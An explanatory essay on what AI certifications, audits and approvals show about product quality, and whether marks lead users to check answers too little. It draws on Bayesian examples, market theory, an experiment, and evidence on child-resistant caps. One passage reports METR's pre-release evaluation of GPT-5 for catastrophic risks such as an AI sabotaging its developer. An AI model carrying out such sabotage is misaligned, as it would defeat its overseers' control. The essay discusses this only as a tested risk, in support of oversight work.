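Businesses that buy AI products often come across certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard published in December 2023 that covers how an organisation manages AI. To get one, a company hires a private certification body, whose auditors read documents, interview staff and check that the company follows its own procedures. They check whether it has an AI policy, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, assigns responsibility for those systems and deals with problems it finds. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

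The standard sets no maximum error rate. Suppose a company finds that its chatbot gives bad advice on 3% of drug questions. It could record this as an acceptable risk, give its reasons, plan to monitor it and still meet the standard. A company that looks for errors may well make a better product than one that does not, but a customer cannot tell from the certificate whether the error rate is 3% or 0.3%.

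Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025 under the heading *Anthropic achieves ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI*. In the text, the company correctly described the certificate as covering its AI management system, named the certifier, Schellman, and listed parts of that system, such as policies on ethical and secure design, testing and monitoring, and defined oversight roles. A careful reader could work out that the auditors had examined procedures, but someone who read only the heading could easily conclude that they had examined Claude and found it responsible. The company wrote nothing false, but "responsible AI" suggests a judgement on the product that is not part of the standard.

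SOC 2 reports mostly concern how a company protects data. An accounting firm examines the company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It might check that former employees promptly lose access to customers' records. Security is always part of the examination, and the company may add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. Processing integrity concerns whether a system processes data completely and as specified, not whether a chatbot's medical advice is true. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

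The full SOC 2 report usually goes only to business customers who agree to keep it confidential, and everyone else sees a badge or a line on a web page. The badge does not show which services the accountants examined, so a person using a free app cannot assume that a report on the company's business product also covers the app. For people who confide in chatbots about their mental health, a SOC 2 report could be evidence that outsiders are unlikely to steal their conversations, but it would not limit what the company or a court could do with them.

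### Audits of frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, also publish safety reports on their own products. These often contain far more about a model's behaviour than any certificate. OpenAI's 2025 report on GPT-5, for example, gave results on a set of realistic health conversations that the company had built with physicians. This comes closer than anything else so far to what the person with the sore back needs. But the developer designed the test, ran it and decided what to publish, and an average score over many health topics might hide poor results on drug combinations.

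Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models must write a framework for managing severe risks. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the framework must describe who is responsible for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. Like ISO/IEC 42001, this part of the code is about how the company is organised. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are among the code's signatories, while Meta has not signed. A developer can gain the legal presumption that it complies with the Act only through official standards, not by signing the code.

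Outside evaluators test some models before or soon after release. METR, a non-profit organisation, tested GPT-5 in 2025 and concluded that the model was unlikely to pose the kinds of catastrophic risk it examined, such as sabotaging an AI company or greatly speeding up AI research. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training, so METR had more evidence than the model's answers alone. But METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. Because OpenAI controlled both METR's access and the release of its findings, a favourable result is somewhat less informative than one from an evaluator with a legal right to inspect the model and publish the results.

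Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a more demanding system. Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits but does not carry them out. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At higher levels, auditors need more access to confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. The fourth involves continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

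Existing marks look the same whether the examination behind them was thorough or superficial, and grading would help with that. However, a level measures how reliable an audit's findings are, not how favorable they are. A user might suppose that a "Level 2" chatbot was safer than a "Level 1" chatbot, when it might only have had a more thorough audit. The proposal covers harmful errors and effects on users as well as misuse and theft of the model, but a company-wide audit would still be unlikely to report on a chatbot's answers about ibuprofen.

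### Products that change after the check

Unlike a car seat, which stays much the same after its safety test, a chatbot may change every few weeks while keeping its name, because the company replaces the model, rewrites its standing instructions or connects it to new sources. Suppose outside evaluators need two months to test each new model, and the developer replaces it every six months. Users would have a result for the current model only two-thirds of the time. If the developer replaced it every two months, evaluators would finish testing each model just as it was replaced.

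The FDA requires a new submission only if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the AI Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification". Requiring a new assessment after every change would be expensive and might delay repairs. Both sets of rules also let makers plan some changes in advance. In the United States, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates, how the maker will test them and what results they must achieve. IntuitionLabs reports that 10.2% of new clearances for AI devices had such a plan by 2025. The AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale, if the provider specified the changes in its first assessment.

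Advance plans seem to suit a tool that reads retinal scans, since the maker can test each update on the same kind of images and compare the error rates. They would be harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because an update that makes it better at writing code could worsen its advice on medicines, and nobody can list in advance everything people will ask it.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate avoids this problem because it covers the organisation. But for the same reason, it would normally remain valid after an update that made the chatbot worse at drug questions. This makes it a poor proxy by the causal standard that Jacovi and colleagues' test suggests, which is that the proxy would have changed if the product had been worse. A certificate tied to one version would meet that standard better, but users would have to know which version they were using.

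| Type of vetting | Object checked | What it does not show | Does it lapse when the model changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA premarket approval or De Novo | Evidence on the device's safety and effectiveness for a stated use | Performance in other uses | Significant changes need new authorisation, unless an agreed plan covers them |
| FDA 510(k) clearance | Equivalence to a device already on the market | Usually, whether patients do better | As above |
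| CE mark under the AI Act, self-assessed (from December 2027) | The provider's own view of its system, documents and procedures | That anyone outside the company looked | After a substantial modification, unless planned in advance |
| CE mark under the AI Act, with a notified body (from December 2027) | Quality management and technical documentation | A guaranteed error rate | As above |
| Commission evaluation of a general-purpose model | Whatever the Commission chooses to investigate | Anything about models it has not evaluated | There is no certificate to lapse; findings may become outdated |
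| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages AI | How accurate or safe a model's answers are | Not normally |
| SOC 2 report | Controls on data and systems, mainly for security | Whether answers are true | Not normally; it covers a past date or period |
| Developer's safety report | The developer's own tests of a named model | What an independent tester would have found | It does not carry over to a new model |
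| Outside evaluation | Selected risks of a named model | Risks the evaluators did not test | It does not carry over to a new model |
| AI Assurance Levels (proposed) | How much confidence an audit of a developer and its systems can justify | Whether a higher level means a safer product | Depends on the level; the highest calls for continuous verification |

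## The case that certification would match reliance to quality

Supporters of certification can accept that today's approvals and certificates rarely show how often an AI product is wrong, but they would take this as a reason to improve them. People cannot inspect a model, so they will judge it by some proxy whatever regulators do, and the realistic choice is between better and worse proxies. Where people already assume that AI products have been vetted, a real system of checks could make that belief true.

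A certifier can also learn things that a user cannot. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of hidden quality. Credence attributes show up only over many observations. Suppose one chatbot gets 1% of drug questions wrong and another 5%. Someone who asks 20 such questions a year would expect at most one error from either and might not notice it, while a certifier who asked 2,000 would find about 20 errors in one and 100 in the other. Outsiders cannot observe "Potemkin attributes" at all, such as how thoroughly a developer tested its product before release, so an auditor needs access to the company to judge them.

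### A visible system of authority

*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) makes the fullest argument that the public should rely on institutions. It starts from the fact that AI affects many people who never chose to use it and may not know it is there. Theories of trust between colleagues, such as that of Mayer et al., assume that the truster can judge the other party's ability and intentions. Nobody can do this for every AI system they encounter, and most people lack the expertise to do it for even one. Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can only trust or distrust AI as an institution, meaning the whole system of rules and enforcement that AI companies work under.

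Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, Knowles and Richards argue that people trust an institution when three parts of it fit together: symbols with a settled meaning, like a doctor's white coat; norms that people see it enforce; and officials with the power to enforce them. For AI, developers would document their systems in a standard form, and outside auditors would examine the documents and have the authority to act on what they found. Ordinary people would rely on "the sanction of authority provided by suitably expert auditors" instead of reading the documents themselves.

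Some common ways of building trust look counterproductive on this account. Knowles and Richards think explaining a model's workings to the public could erode trust, because it suggests each person has to judge the model for themselves. They also object to having many companies certify themselves. Announcing that a harmful system has been found and withdrawn should help, because it shows people that the rules are enforced.

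Knowles and Richards argue from theory and do not test whether visible penalties make people's trust greater or more accurate. Their argument also seems to suit some cases better than others. A job applicant can do little about the software that sorts their CV, so they need somebody else to remove bad systems. The person asking about ibuprofen can still ring a pharmacist, and may need to, because even a chatbot that auditors approve will get some answers wrong. Knowles and Richards want people to live "both unconcerned and unharmed" by AI, but being unconcerned is safe only if auditors catch most of the harm.

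In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, 89% supported requiring independent, third-party review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment, 53% of them strongly. The margin of error was 2.8 percentage points. The reported answers included no neutral option and the question mentioned no costs. Both omissions probably raised the figure, but most people would probably still support review if the question were better worded.

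People agree much less about who should have the authority. When Verasight asked whether respondents trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI at six or more. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Among those who chose a kind of organisation, more than half chose a multinational or public-private partnership. This is a difficulty for Knowles and Richards's system, which depends on an authority that the public recognises.

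### Why good products need a way to prove it

Economists have a different argument for certification, based on how markets can fail when buyers cannot judge quality. Akerlof (1970) made this argument in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using the example of used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car. An owner knows whether a car is a lemon but a buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Many owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

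*Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004) gives a numerical example. A good used car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and $1,600 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $1,000 to a buyer and $800 to its owner. If 40% of cars are lemons, a random car is worth $1,600 to a buyer, just enough for owners of good cars to sell. If half are lemons, a random car is worth only $1,500 to a buyer, so owners of good cars refuse to sell and only lemons are sold, even though buyers would pay $2,000 for a car they knew was good.

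Many chatbots are free, so the damage would probably be to quality more than to price. Careful testing of medical advice costs money, and a developer gains little from it if users cannot tell which chatbots have been tested. Poor quality may be harder to notice in AI than in used cars. A driver soon finds out that a car is a lemon, but someone who follows bad advice about tablets may never connect it with a later stomach bleed.

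This weakens some of the usual remedies. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing. Brand names work partly because disappointed customers can punish the company by going elsewhere, but they must first notice that the product failed. A guarantee would move the risk to the seller and provide the compensation that a third of young investors wrongly expected, but the user would still have to notice the failure and prove its cause. Certification avoids this difficulty because the certifier looks for failures directly.

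Good developers might not need certification, because they could publish their own results. Economic theory predicts that almost all developers would do so, through a process called unravelling. Suppose four chatbots answer 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% of drug questions correctly, and only their developers know which is which. Users who see no results expect the average, about 81%, so the developers of the best two chatbots gain by publishing. The remaining two chatbots average 70%, so the developer of the 80% chatbot now gains by publishing too. Only the developer of the worst chatbot stays silent, and users can infer that its results are poor.

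*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews why voluntary disclosure often fails in practice. Full disclosure requires that disclosing cost nothing, that outsiders can verify what is disclosed, that sellers know their own quality, and that quality has a single, well-defined dimension. Few of these conditions hold for chatbots. For example, a developer may never have measured how its product handles drug combinations, so its silence does not necessarily mean that the results were bad. Cost can also prevent disclosure. In Autor's example of a market where each painting is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, an owner who values a painting at less than $10,000 would not gain from buying a $5,000 appraisal. A small developer with a good product might likewise go without a certificate.

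Unravelling also requires users to assume the worst about a product whose maker publishes no test results. People who assume vetting suppose instead that such a product must have passed some check. Dranove and Jin suggest that patients may do this when they keep believing that their own hospital is above average even though it has published no scores. Assumed vetting therefore protects bad products, which is a reason to make testing compulsory or to give users a mark whose absence they would notice.

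### How much a user can learn from a mark

Suppose that 60% of health chatbots are sound, meaning that they rarely make dangerous mistakes, and that a certifier gives its mark to 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. Of 100 chatbots, 54 are sound and marked, 12 unsound and marked, 6 sound and unmarked, and 28 unsound and unmarked. A chatbot with the mark is sound with probability

0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12) ≈ 82%

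and one without it is sound with probability

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.28) ≈ 18%.

A user who knew nothing about marks would have put both at 60%. So even a certifier that passes almost a third of bad products can be very useful.

The general rule is easiest to see in odds. If the certifier marks a share *a* of sound products and a share *b* of unsound ones, then

odds that a marked product is sound = odds before seeing the mark × (*a* / *b*)

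Here the odds rise from 1.5 (60 to 40) to 4.5. Jacovi and colleagues' test suggests asking whether the certifier would have withheld the mark from a worse product, and the ratio *a*/*b* quantifies the answer. If *a* and *b* are equal, the ratio is 1 and the user learns nothing from the mark.

| Share of sound products marked | Share of unsound products marked | Chance a marked product is sound | Chance an unmarked product is sound |
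|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 93% | 14% |
| 90% | 30% | 82% | 18% |
| 90% | 60% | 69% | 27% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 30% | 71% | 52% |
| 10% | 1% | 94% | 58% |
| 30% | 50% | 47% | 68% |

*All rows assume that 60% of products are sound.*

The row in which the certifier marks 10% of sound products and 1% of unsound ones resembles a strict voluntary scheme that few companies join. The mark is strong evidence that a product is sound, but a missing mark is almost no evidence that it is unsound, and a user who avoided every unmarked product would reject many good ones. In the last row, makers of bad products get the mark more often than makers of good ones, so users would do better to avoid marked products.

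The user also needs to know roughly what share of products are sound before certification. The original certifier marks 90% of sound products and 30% of unsound ones. If nine in ten products are sound, a marked product has a 96% chance of being sound, but if only two in ten are, the chance is 43%. Most marked products can therefore be unsound in a market full of unsound products, even though the certifier's error rates are the same.

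Checking an answer is worthwhile if it costs less than the expected loss from a wrong answer. Suppose that sound chatbots get 2% of answers wrong and unsound ones 20%. A user should then expect errors in about 5% of answers from a marked chatbot and 17% from an unmarked one. If a wrong answer would cost £300, the expected loss is about £16 with the mark and £50 without it, so a check that takes £20 worth of time is worthwhile only for the unmarked chatbot. If a wrong answer would cost £1,000, the user should check both. The mark helps people check the answers that are most likely to be wrong, which is what supporters mean by certification matching reliance to quality.

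### A simulated market of AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested whether people can use such information. They paid 330 people to make 30 decisions each, ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins and a wrong one earned nothing. After each decision, participants learned the result and were given ten new systems, so nobody could find a good system and stay with it.

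Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones only 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others, under partial disclosure, also saw an accuracy score from testing. All the good systems had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, whose poor training data made them fail in use. A high score therefore worked much like the mark in the example above, with *a* at 100% and *b* at 33%. Under full disclosure, another 30 people in the market with nine bad systems saw data quality as well as accuracy, and could identify the good system with certainty.

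Erlei and colleagues compared participants with a Bayesian chooser, who combines the score with the share of bad systems using the arithmetic above and then picks the option that pays most on average. They assumed people answering alone would be right 55% of the time and so earn 16.5 coins per decision.

| | 3 of 10 bad | 6 of 10 bad | 9 of 10 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected coins, answering alone | 16.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
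| Expected coins, random system | 20.3 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Expected coins, system with a high score | 24.2 | 19.5 | 10.1 |
| Expected coins, system known to be good | not tested | not tested | 27 |
| When a Bayesian would delegate | Always | Only if scores are shown | Only with full disclosure |
| Share of decisions participants delegated, with no or partial disclosure | 60% | 48% | 33% |
| Extra correct answers per ten decisions from showing scores | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 (not significant) |

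*The expected coins follow from the accuracies that Erlei and colleagues state. Their own payoff table differs slightly in the first and last markets but implies the same choices.*

In all three markets, participants who saw scores picked bad systems significantly less often. The benefit was large where three or six systems were bad. Without scores, people facing six bad systems earned 39 coins less per ten decisions than people facing three. With scores, people facing six earned only about 14 coins less than people facing three without scores, a difference of roughly half a correct answer. The scores, though imperfect, made up for most of the harm from doubling the number of bad systems.

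But showing scores did not significantly change how often people delegated. A Bayesian in the middle market would never delegate without scores and always delegate with them, whereas participants delegated about half the time either way. Scores also did not increase the share of people who made the more profitable choice between delegating and answering alone. Participants who saw no scores overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three, underestimated it when there were six or nine, and improved little over the 30 rounds.

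In the market with nine bad systems, participants with no or partial disclosure still delegated a third of their decisions, although they would have earned more on average by answering alone. The scores could easily have misled them. Three of the four systems with a high score were bad, so a system labelled as about 90% accurate would be right only 34% of the time on average. Participants could have inferred from the six low scores that nine systems were bad, because Erlei and colleagues told them that a third of bad systems had high scores, but it seems unlikely that many did so. Erlei and colleagues report that the share of delegated decisions going to bad systems was 55 percentage points "too high". That cannot be the excess over a user who always picked a high score, because such a user would get a bad system 75% of the time and the total would exceed 100%.

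With full disclosure, people almost always avoided bad systems and got about three more answers in ten right than those with no disclosure. Yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could pick a system that was right 90% of the time. On average, they earned 147 fewer coins, or about 18% less, than if they had always delegated. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI, but the experiment did not measure any of these. Participants' willingness to take risks did not explain how often they delegated.

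These results should encourage supporters of certification, because they suggest that ordinary people can use an imperfect label to choose between products. They also count against the fear that good news about an AI will make everyone follow it blindly. But the experiment's conditions were more favourable to labels than those in real life would be. The scores were honest and free, and participants knew how often the scores were misleading. The bad systems were also extraordinarily bad, given that a coin toss would be right half the time on these questions. Choosing a chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time over one that is wrong 5% of the time would bring a much smaller gain.

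### What the view requires

The argument depends on certifiers giving the mark to good products much more often than to bad ones. Cihon and colleagues recommend that assessors be independent, gather their own evidence instead of relying on the company's documents, and repeat the assessment as the product changes. They also think failure should have consequences serious enough to deter weak applicants. Certifiers who depend on developers' fees may find some of this hard.

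Even an honest certifier may apply the wrong criteria. Companies may meet a standard that fails to achieve its purpose, which Cihon and colleagues call means-ends decoupling. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be an example if people took it as evidence of accurate answers. Criteria can also be too narrow. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work in which firms that must disclose one kind of quality invest in it and neglect the others. A developer might train its chatbot to pass a certifier's questions about drugs while its advice on mental health got worse.

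Users must also interpret the mark correctly, which requires knowing its scope and having some idea of how many products deserve it. Few people will ever know a certifier's error rates. A regulator could help by keeping the worst products off the market, since a mark is more reliable when most products are sound. It could also print an error rate on the label instead of a symbol.

Finally, a mark does not show which answers are wrong, so people must keep checking when the stakes are high. Erlei and colleagues could not test this, because participants who delegated a decision could not see the AI's answer and reject it. In the earlier example, the unmarked chatbot got 17% of answers wrong and the marked one got 5% wrong. Someone who reliably checked more than about 70% of the unmarked chatbot's answers would act on fewer wrong answers than someone who never checked the marked chatbot's.

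## The case that certification would make people rely too much

Critics of certification doubt that people would keep checking answers from a product with a certification mark. They expect users to assume the mark means more than the certifier established, and to take less care because they feel protected. Users could then act on more wrong answers than they would without the mark, even if the certifier was honest and the marked products were better.

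### Auditing as reassurance

Much of this view goes back to Michael Power, an accounting scholar who studied the spread of auditing through British public services in the 1980s and 1990s. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that audits often reassure people more reliably than they inform them. Auditors seldom have the time or expertise to judge the work itself, such as how well a surgeon operates, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling the work. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit. The public ends up trusting the auditors instead of the surgeons, but is no better at judging auditors. When an audited organisation fails, people usually demand stricter audits and rarely come to doubt auditing itself.

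This fits an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate rather well, since its auditors look at a company's procedures. But Power was interpreting how audits work and did not measure whether the public felt more comfort than the audits justified. Checking systems of control can also be useful, because a hospital that records its surgical deaths will probably notice a bad surgeon sooner. Knowles and Richards, who want people to be unconcerned because auditors are watching, would presumably say that audits are meant to provide this comfort. They and Power disagree mainly about whether auditors learn enough to justify it.

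Several writers on AI doubt that current audits justify trust in the products they cover. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, predicted that AI audits would probably become a superficial "checkbox" exercise. It argued that nobody had settled which harms an audit should look for, so whoever ran one could confine it to the issues that threatened the company least. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, call current approaches potentially "actively harmful" and warn that internal audits easily become "safety-washing". They still regard external audits with credible standards as promising, so they object mainly to bad certification.

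Credible standards seem scarce, at least in research. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of studies on auditing AI within larger systems, found that fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. The review concludes that these audits are closer to ordinary evaluations, although the word "audit" leads people to expect more assurance.

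### An audit standard in the courts

The use of DNA software in American courts shows that having a standard may not be enough. When a crime-scene sample contains DNA from several people, laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to estimate how strongly the DNA points to a suspect. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in 2025 that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide. A laboratory must test such a program before using it in casework, and a 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets requirements for the tests.

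*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard with five published reports of such tests, which it treats as audits. All five could pass as compliant, but all fell short of the standard's own aims. For example, under the standard, laboratories are meant to restrict their use of the software where it fails in testing. The reports avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions. They could still comply because the standard's instructions were often to "address" or "consider" a matter, with no minimum amount of testing specified.

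Like a chatbot's users, few judges could test the software themselves. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court counted the program's compliance with standards, including the ASB's, in favour of admitting its results. The courts in *Ortiz* and *Johnston* were more careful and excluded results because the samples fell outside the range for which the laboratory had shown that the software worked. So people can respect an audit's scope if they have the full report, a duty to read it and, presumably, opposing lawyers to point out its limits. Someone who sees a mark on an app has none of these. Jin and colleagues examined reports but did not test the software, which may well be accurate in most cases.

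Certifiers could make users' trust in their marks more justified by withdrawing outdated ones promptly. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes "live certification", in which a certificate stays valid only while the assumptions behind it hold. A material change to the product would automatically downgrade the certificate or flag it for review. This would help with outdated marks, but users could misread a valid one as easily as before.

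### The cost of misreading a mark

In the earlier example, 60% of health chatbots are sound, and the share rises to 82% among those with the mark. Suppose a user assumes that the certifier is much stricter than it is and marks only 5% of unsound chatbots instead of 30%. They would expect 54 chatbots in 100 to be sound and marked and only 2 to be unsound and marked, so they would put the chance that a marked chatbot is sound at

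0.54 / (0.54 + 0.02) ≈ 96%.

This user thinks that one marked chatbot in 28 is unsound, when the true figure is two in 11.

The mistake matters if it changes what the user does. Suppose sound chatbots get 2% of answers wrong and unsound ones 10%, a smaller gap than in the previous example. If checking an answer still takes £20 worth of time, it is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer would cost more than £20 divided by the error rate.

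| What the user believes | Expected share of wrong answers | Check if an error would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known about the chatbot | 5.2% | £385 |
| Marked, by the actual certifier | 3.5% | £579 |
| Marked, by the imagined strict certifier | 2.3% | £875 |

A user who reads the mark correctly rightly stops checking answers where an error would cost between £385 and £579. A user who misreads it also stops checking answers where an error would cost between £579 and £875. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because on an answer with £800 at stake, the user saves £20 of time but accepts an expected loss of about £28.

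Misunderstanding what a mark covers could cost users more. Suppose the mark certifies data security and is unrelated to accuracy. The chatbot then gets 5.2% of answers wrong, the same as one picked at random. But a user who thinks the mark shows that the chatbot passed a strict accuracy test will skip every worthwhile check when between £385 and £875 is at stake. Surveys have found that many people misunderstand even drug approval, which is far more familiar than any AI certificate.

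### How less checking can cancel out a better product

A user can also end up acting on more errors when the product is better. A chatbot picked at random gets this share of answers wrong:

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%

A user who checks half the answers, and whose checks catch every error, acts on wrong answers 2.6% of the time. A marked chatbot gets this share wrong:

(0.54 × 2% + 0.12 × 10%) / 0.66 ≈ 3.5%

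If the user switches to a chatbot with a certification mark, which is wrong 3.5% of the time, and now checks only a fifth of its answers, they act on wrong answers 0.8 × 3.5% ≈ 2.8% of the time. The chatbot makes a third fewer errors than the old one, but the user acts on slightly more wrong answers than before.

The break-even point is the share of checked answers, *k*, at which the two outcomes are equal:

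3.45% × (1 − *k*) = 2.6%, so *k* ≈ 25%

A user who cuts their checking from 50% to below 25% acts on more wrong answers than before. With a smaller cut they keep part of the benefit, and a cut to 40% would keep about 60% of it.

Break-even depends heavily on how careful the user was to begin with.

| Share checked before | Wrong answers acted on before | Share the user must still check to avoid doing worse |
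|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 85% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 70% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 25% |
| 30% | 3.6% | None |

The argument therefore applies mainly to careful people. Anyone who used to check fewer than about a third of answers cannot act on more errors after switching to a marked product, even if they stop checking. Someone who used to check 90% would lose the whole benefit by checking only 85%.

Acting on more errors also doesn't necessarily make a user worse off. Over 100 answers, the user who goes from checking half to checking a fifth makes 30 fewer checks, saving £600 worth of time, and acts on about 0.16 more wrong answers. They would be worse off only if acting on a wrong answer cost more than about £3,700 on average. Most wrong answers cost far less than that, though one that led someone to take a dangerous combination of medicines could easily cost more.

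The gap between good and bad products also matters. If unsound chatbots got 20% of answers wrong, as in the previous example, the same user would act on wrong answers 4.2% of the time after the change, down from 4.6%. But these calculations assume that the mark moves people to better products. Someone whose usual chatbot receives a mark gets the same answers as before. If it is a typical marked chatbot, the share of its answers that are wrong and unchecked rises from 1.7% to 2.8% when the user goes from checking half of them to checking a fifth.

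The drop to a fifth is a made-up figure, and only experiments with labelled AI products can show how much less people actually check. But there is a long-running dispute about the same mechanism with medicine bottles.

### Child-resistant caps

In 1972 the FDA required child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), the economist W. Kip Viscusi compared national poisoning rates among children under five before and after the change. He reported no significant effect on aspirin poisonings. Meanwhile, painkiller poisonings rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980. Higher sales explained some of this, but Viscusi attributed 47% of the increase to an unexplained upward shift that began in 1972. He estimated that the rule caused a net increase of 3,500 poisonings a year, or roughly one for every 5,000 young children.

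Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, a blog post that reprints Viscusi's conclusion, misstates the 3,500 poisonings as 3,500 deaths. That cannot be right, because the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities from 1972–2018* reports 216 poisoning deaths of all kinds in this age group in 1972 and 55 in 1981.

Viscusi argued that the caps had lulled parents into taking less care. Some left the caps off because they were hard to open. Others left bottles within easier reach because they thought they were "childproof", although a cap could pass the official test even if some children managed to open it. These parents misread a mark much as the user who imagines a strict certifier does.

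Viscusi also argued that many precautions cover several products at once. A parent who stops locking the medicine cupboard exposes a child to everything in it, including bottles with ordinary caps, which would explain why poisonings rose among products the rule did not cover. If AI users behaved similarly, marks on some chatbots would make people less careful with all of them. In the example, unmarked chatbots get 8.6% of answers wrong. A user who checked a fifth of those chatbots' answers instead of half would act on a wrong answer 6.9% of the time instead of 4.3%.

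The weak point in Viscusi's argument is that he inferred parents' behaviour largely from national poisoning figures. Anything else that changed around 1972, such as how often families reported poisonings, could have contributed to the shift that sales did not explain. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, Viscusi again attributed the pattern partly to parents' carelessness, but conceded that he could not separate the rule's precise contribution from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s. Part of his explanation also does not apply to AI. Parents left caps off because the caps were a nuisance, whereas a certificate requires no effort from the user.

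### Fewer children died

Gregory Rodgers of the CPSC studied deaths instead of poisonings and reached a much more favourable conclusion. The Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996) reported that he credited the packaging with a 45% fall in annual deaths among young children from swallowing prescription drugs, or about 460 lives saved since the requirement for those drugs began in 1974. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* puts the total at about 700 with aspirin included. The agency's staff allowed for the general decline in accidental deaths among children and for changes in how much of each drug people used.

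CDC's *Unintentional Poisoning Among Young Children* notes that reported cases of children swallowing regulated products, including aspirin, also declined after the packaging law. This is compatible with Viscusi's result, because he asked whether the new caps had changed the trend, and cases can keep falling without any change in trend.

In *National Poison Prevention Week Reminds Consumers To Protect Young Children From Poisons* (1981), the CPSC credited safety closures on medicines and household chemicals with preventing about 65,000 injuries in 1980 alone. Viscusi's estimate covers fewer products, but he reported a similar rise in poisonings from prescription drugs and cleaning agents, so the two accounts disagree about whether the caps helped at all. Each depends on a guess about how many children would have been poisoned without the caps.

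Neither Viscusi nor Rodgers had a comparison group of similar families who kept ordinary caps. Rodgers had the more reliable outcome measure, since officials record nearly all deaths but hear of only some poisonings. His adjustments also make it less likely that he credited the caps with a general improvement in child safety. But he worked for the agency whose rule he was assessing, and he could not have detected harm from other products because he counted only deaths from drugs that had the caps. Viscusi's data could reveal such harm but could not show that careless parents had caused it. Both could be right if the caps slowed children down enough that they swallowed fewer tablets each time, since deaths would then fall even if poisonings did not.

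The CPSC's count of all poisoning deaths would include any spillover to uncapped products. Deaths were already down 38% by 1974, so the caps on prescription drugs cannot explain most of the early fall. But the total fell by three-quarters in nine years, so any extra deaths from careless parents must have been few compared with the lives saved by caps, better treatment and other changes.

### Whether people give up all the benefit

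Economists and psychologists use the term "risk compensation" for people taking less care because something has made them safer. Some of this is sensible, since a precaution is worth less when the danger is smaller. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021), in a discussion of self-driving cars, describes the extreme version, Gerald Wilde's risk homeostasis theory, in which people respond to safer products with riskier behaviour until accidents return to their old level. If that were generally true, certification could not make people safer.

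Compensation usually seems to be partial. Cohen and Einav (2003) studied seat belt laws across the United States and found that wearing belts reduced road deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

Cigarette lighters are a closer parallel to caps, and researchers have measured the precautions people take with them directly. Viscusi and Cavallo (1994), in *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, had 200 people try lighters with a child-resistant mechanism at home. In the test, 5% of the children could work the new lighter, compared with 38% for an ordinary one. Parents' sense of danger fell by 38%, and 48% thought parents would be less careful about where they left such lighters. But Viscusi and Cavallo found no clear evidence that people overestimated the lighters'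 safety. They expected injuries to children to fall by at least half, even after allowing for the reduced care.

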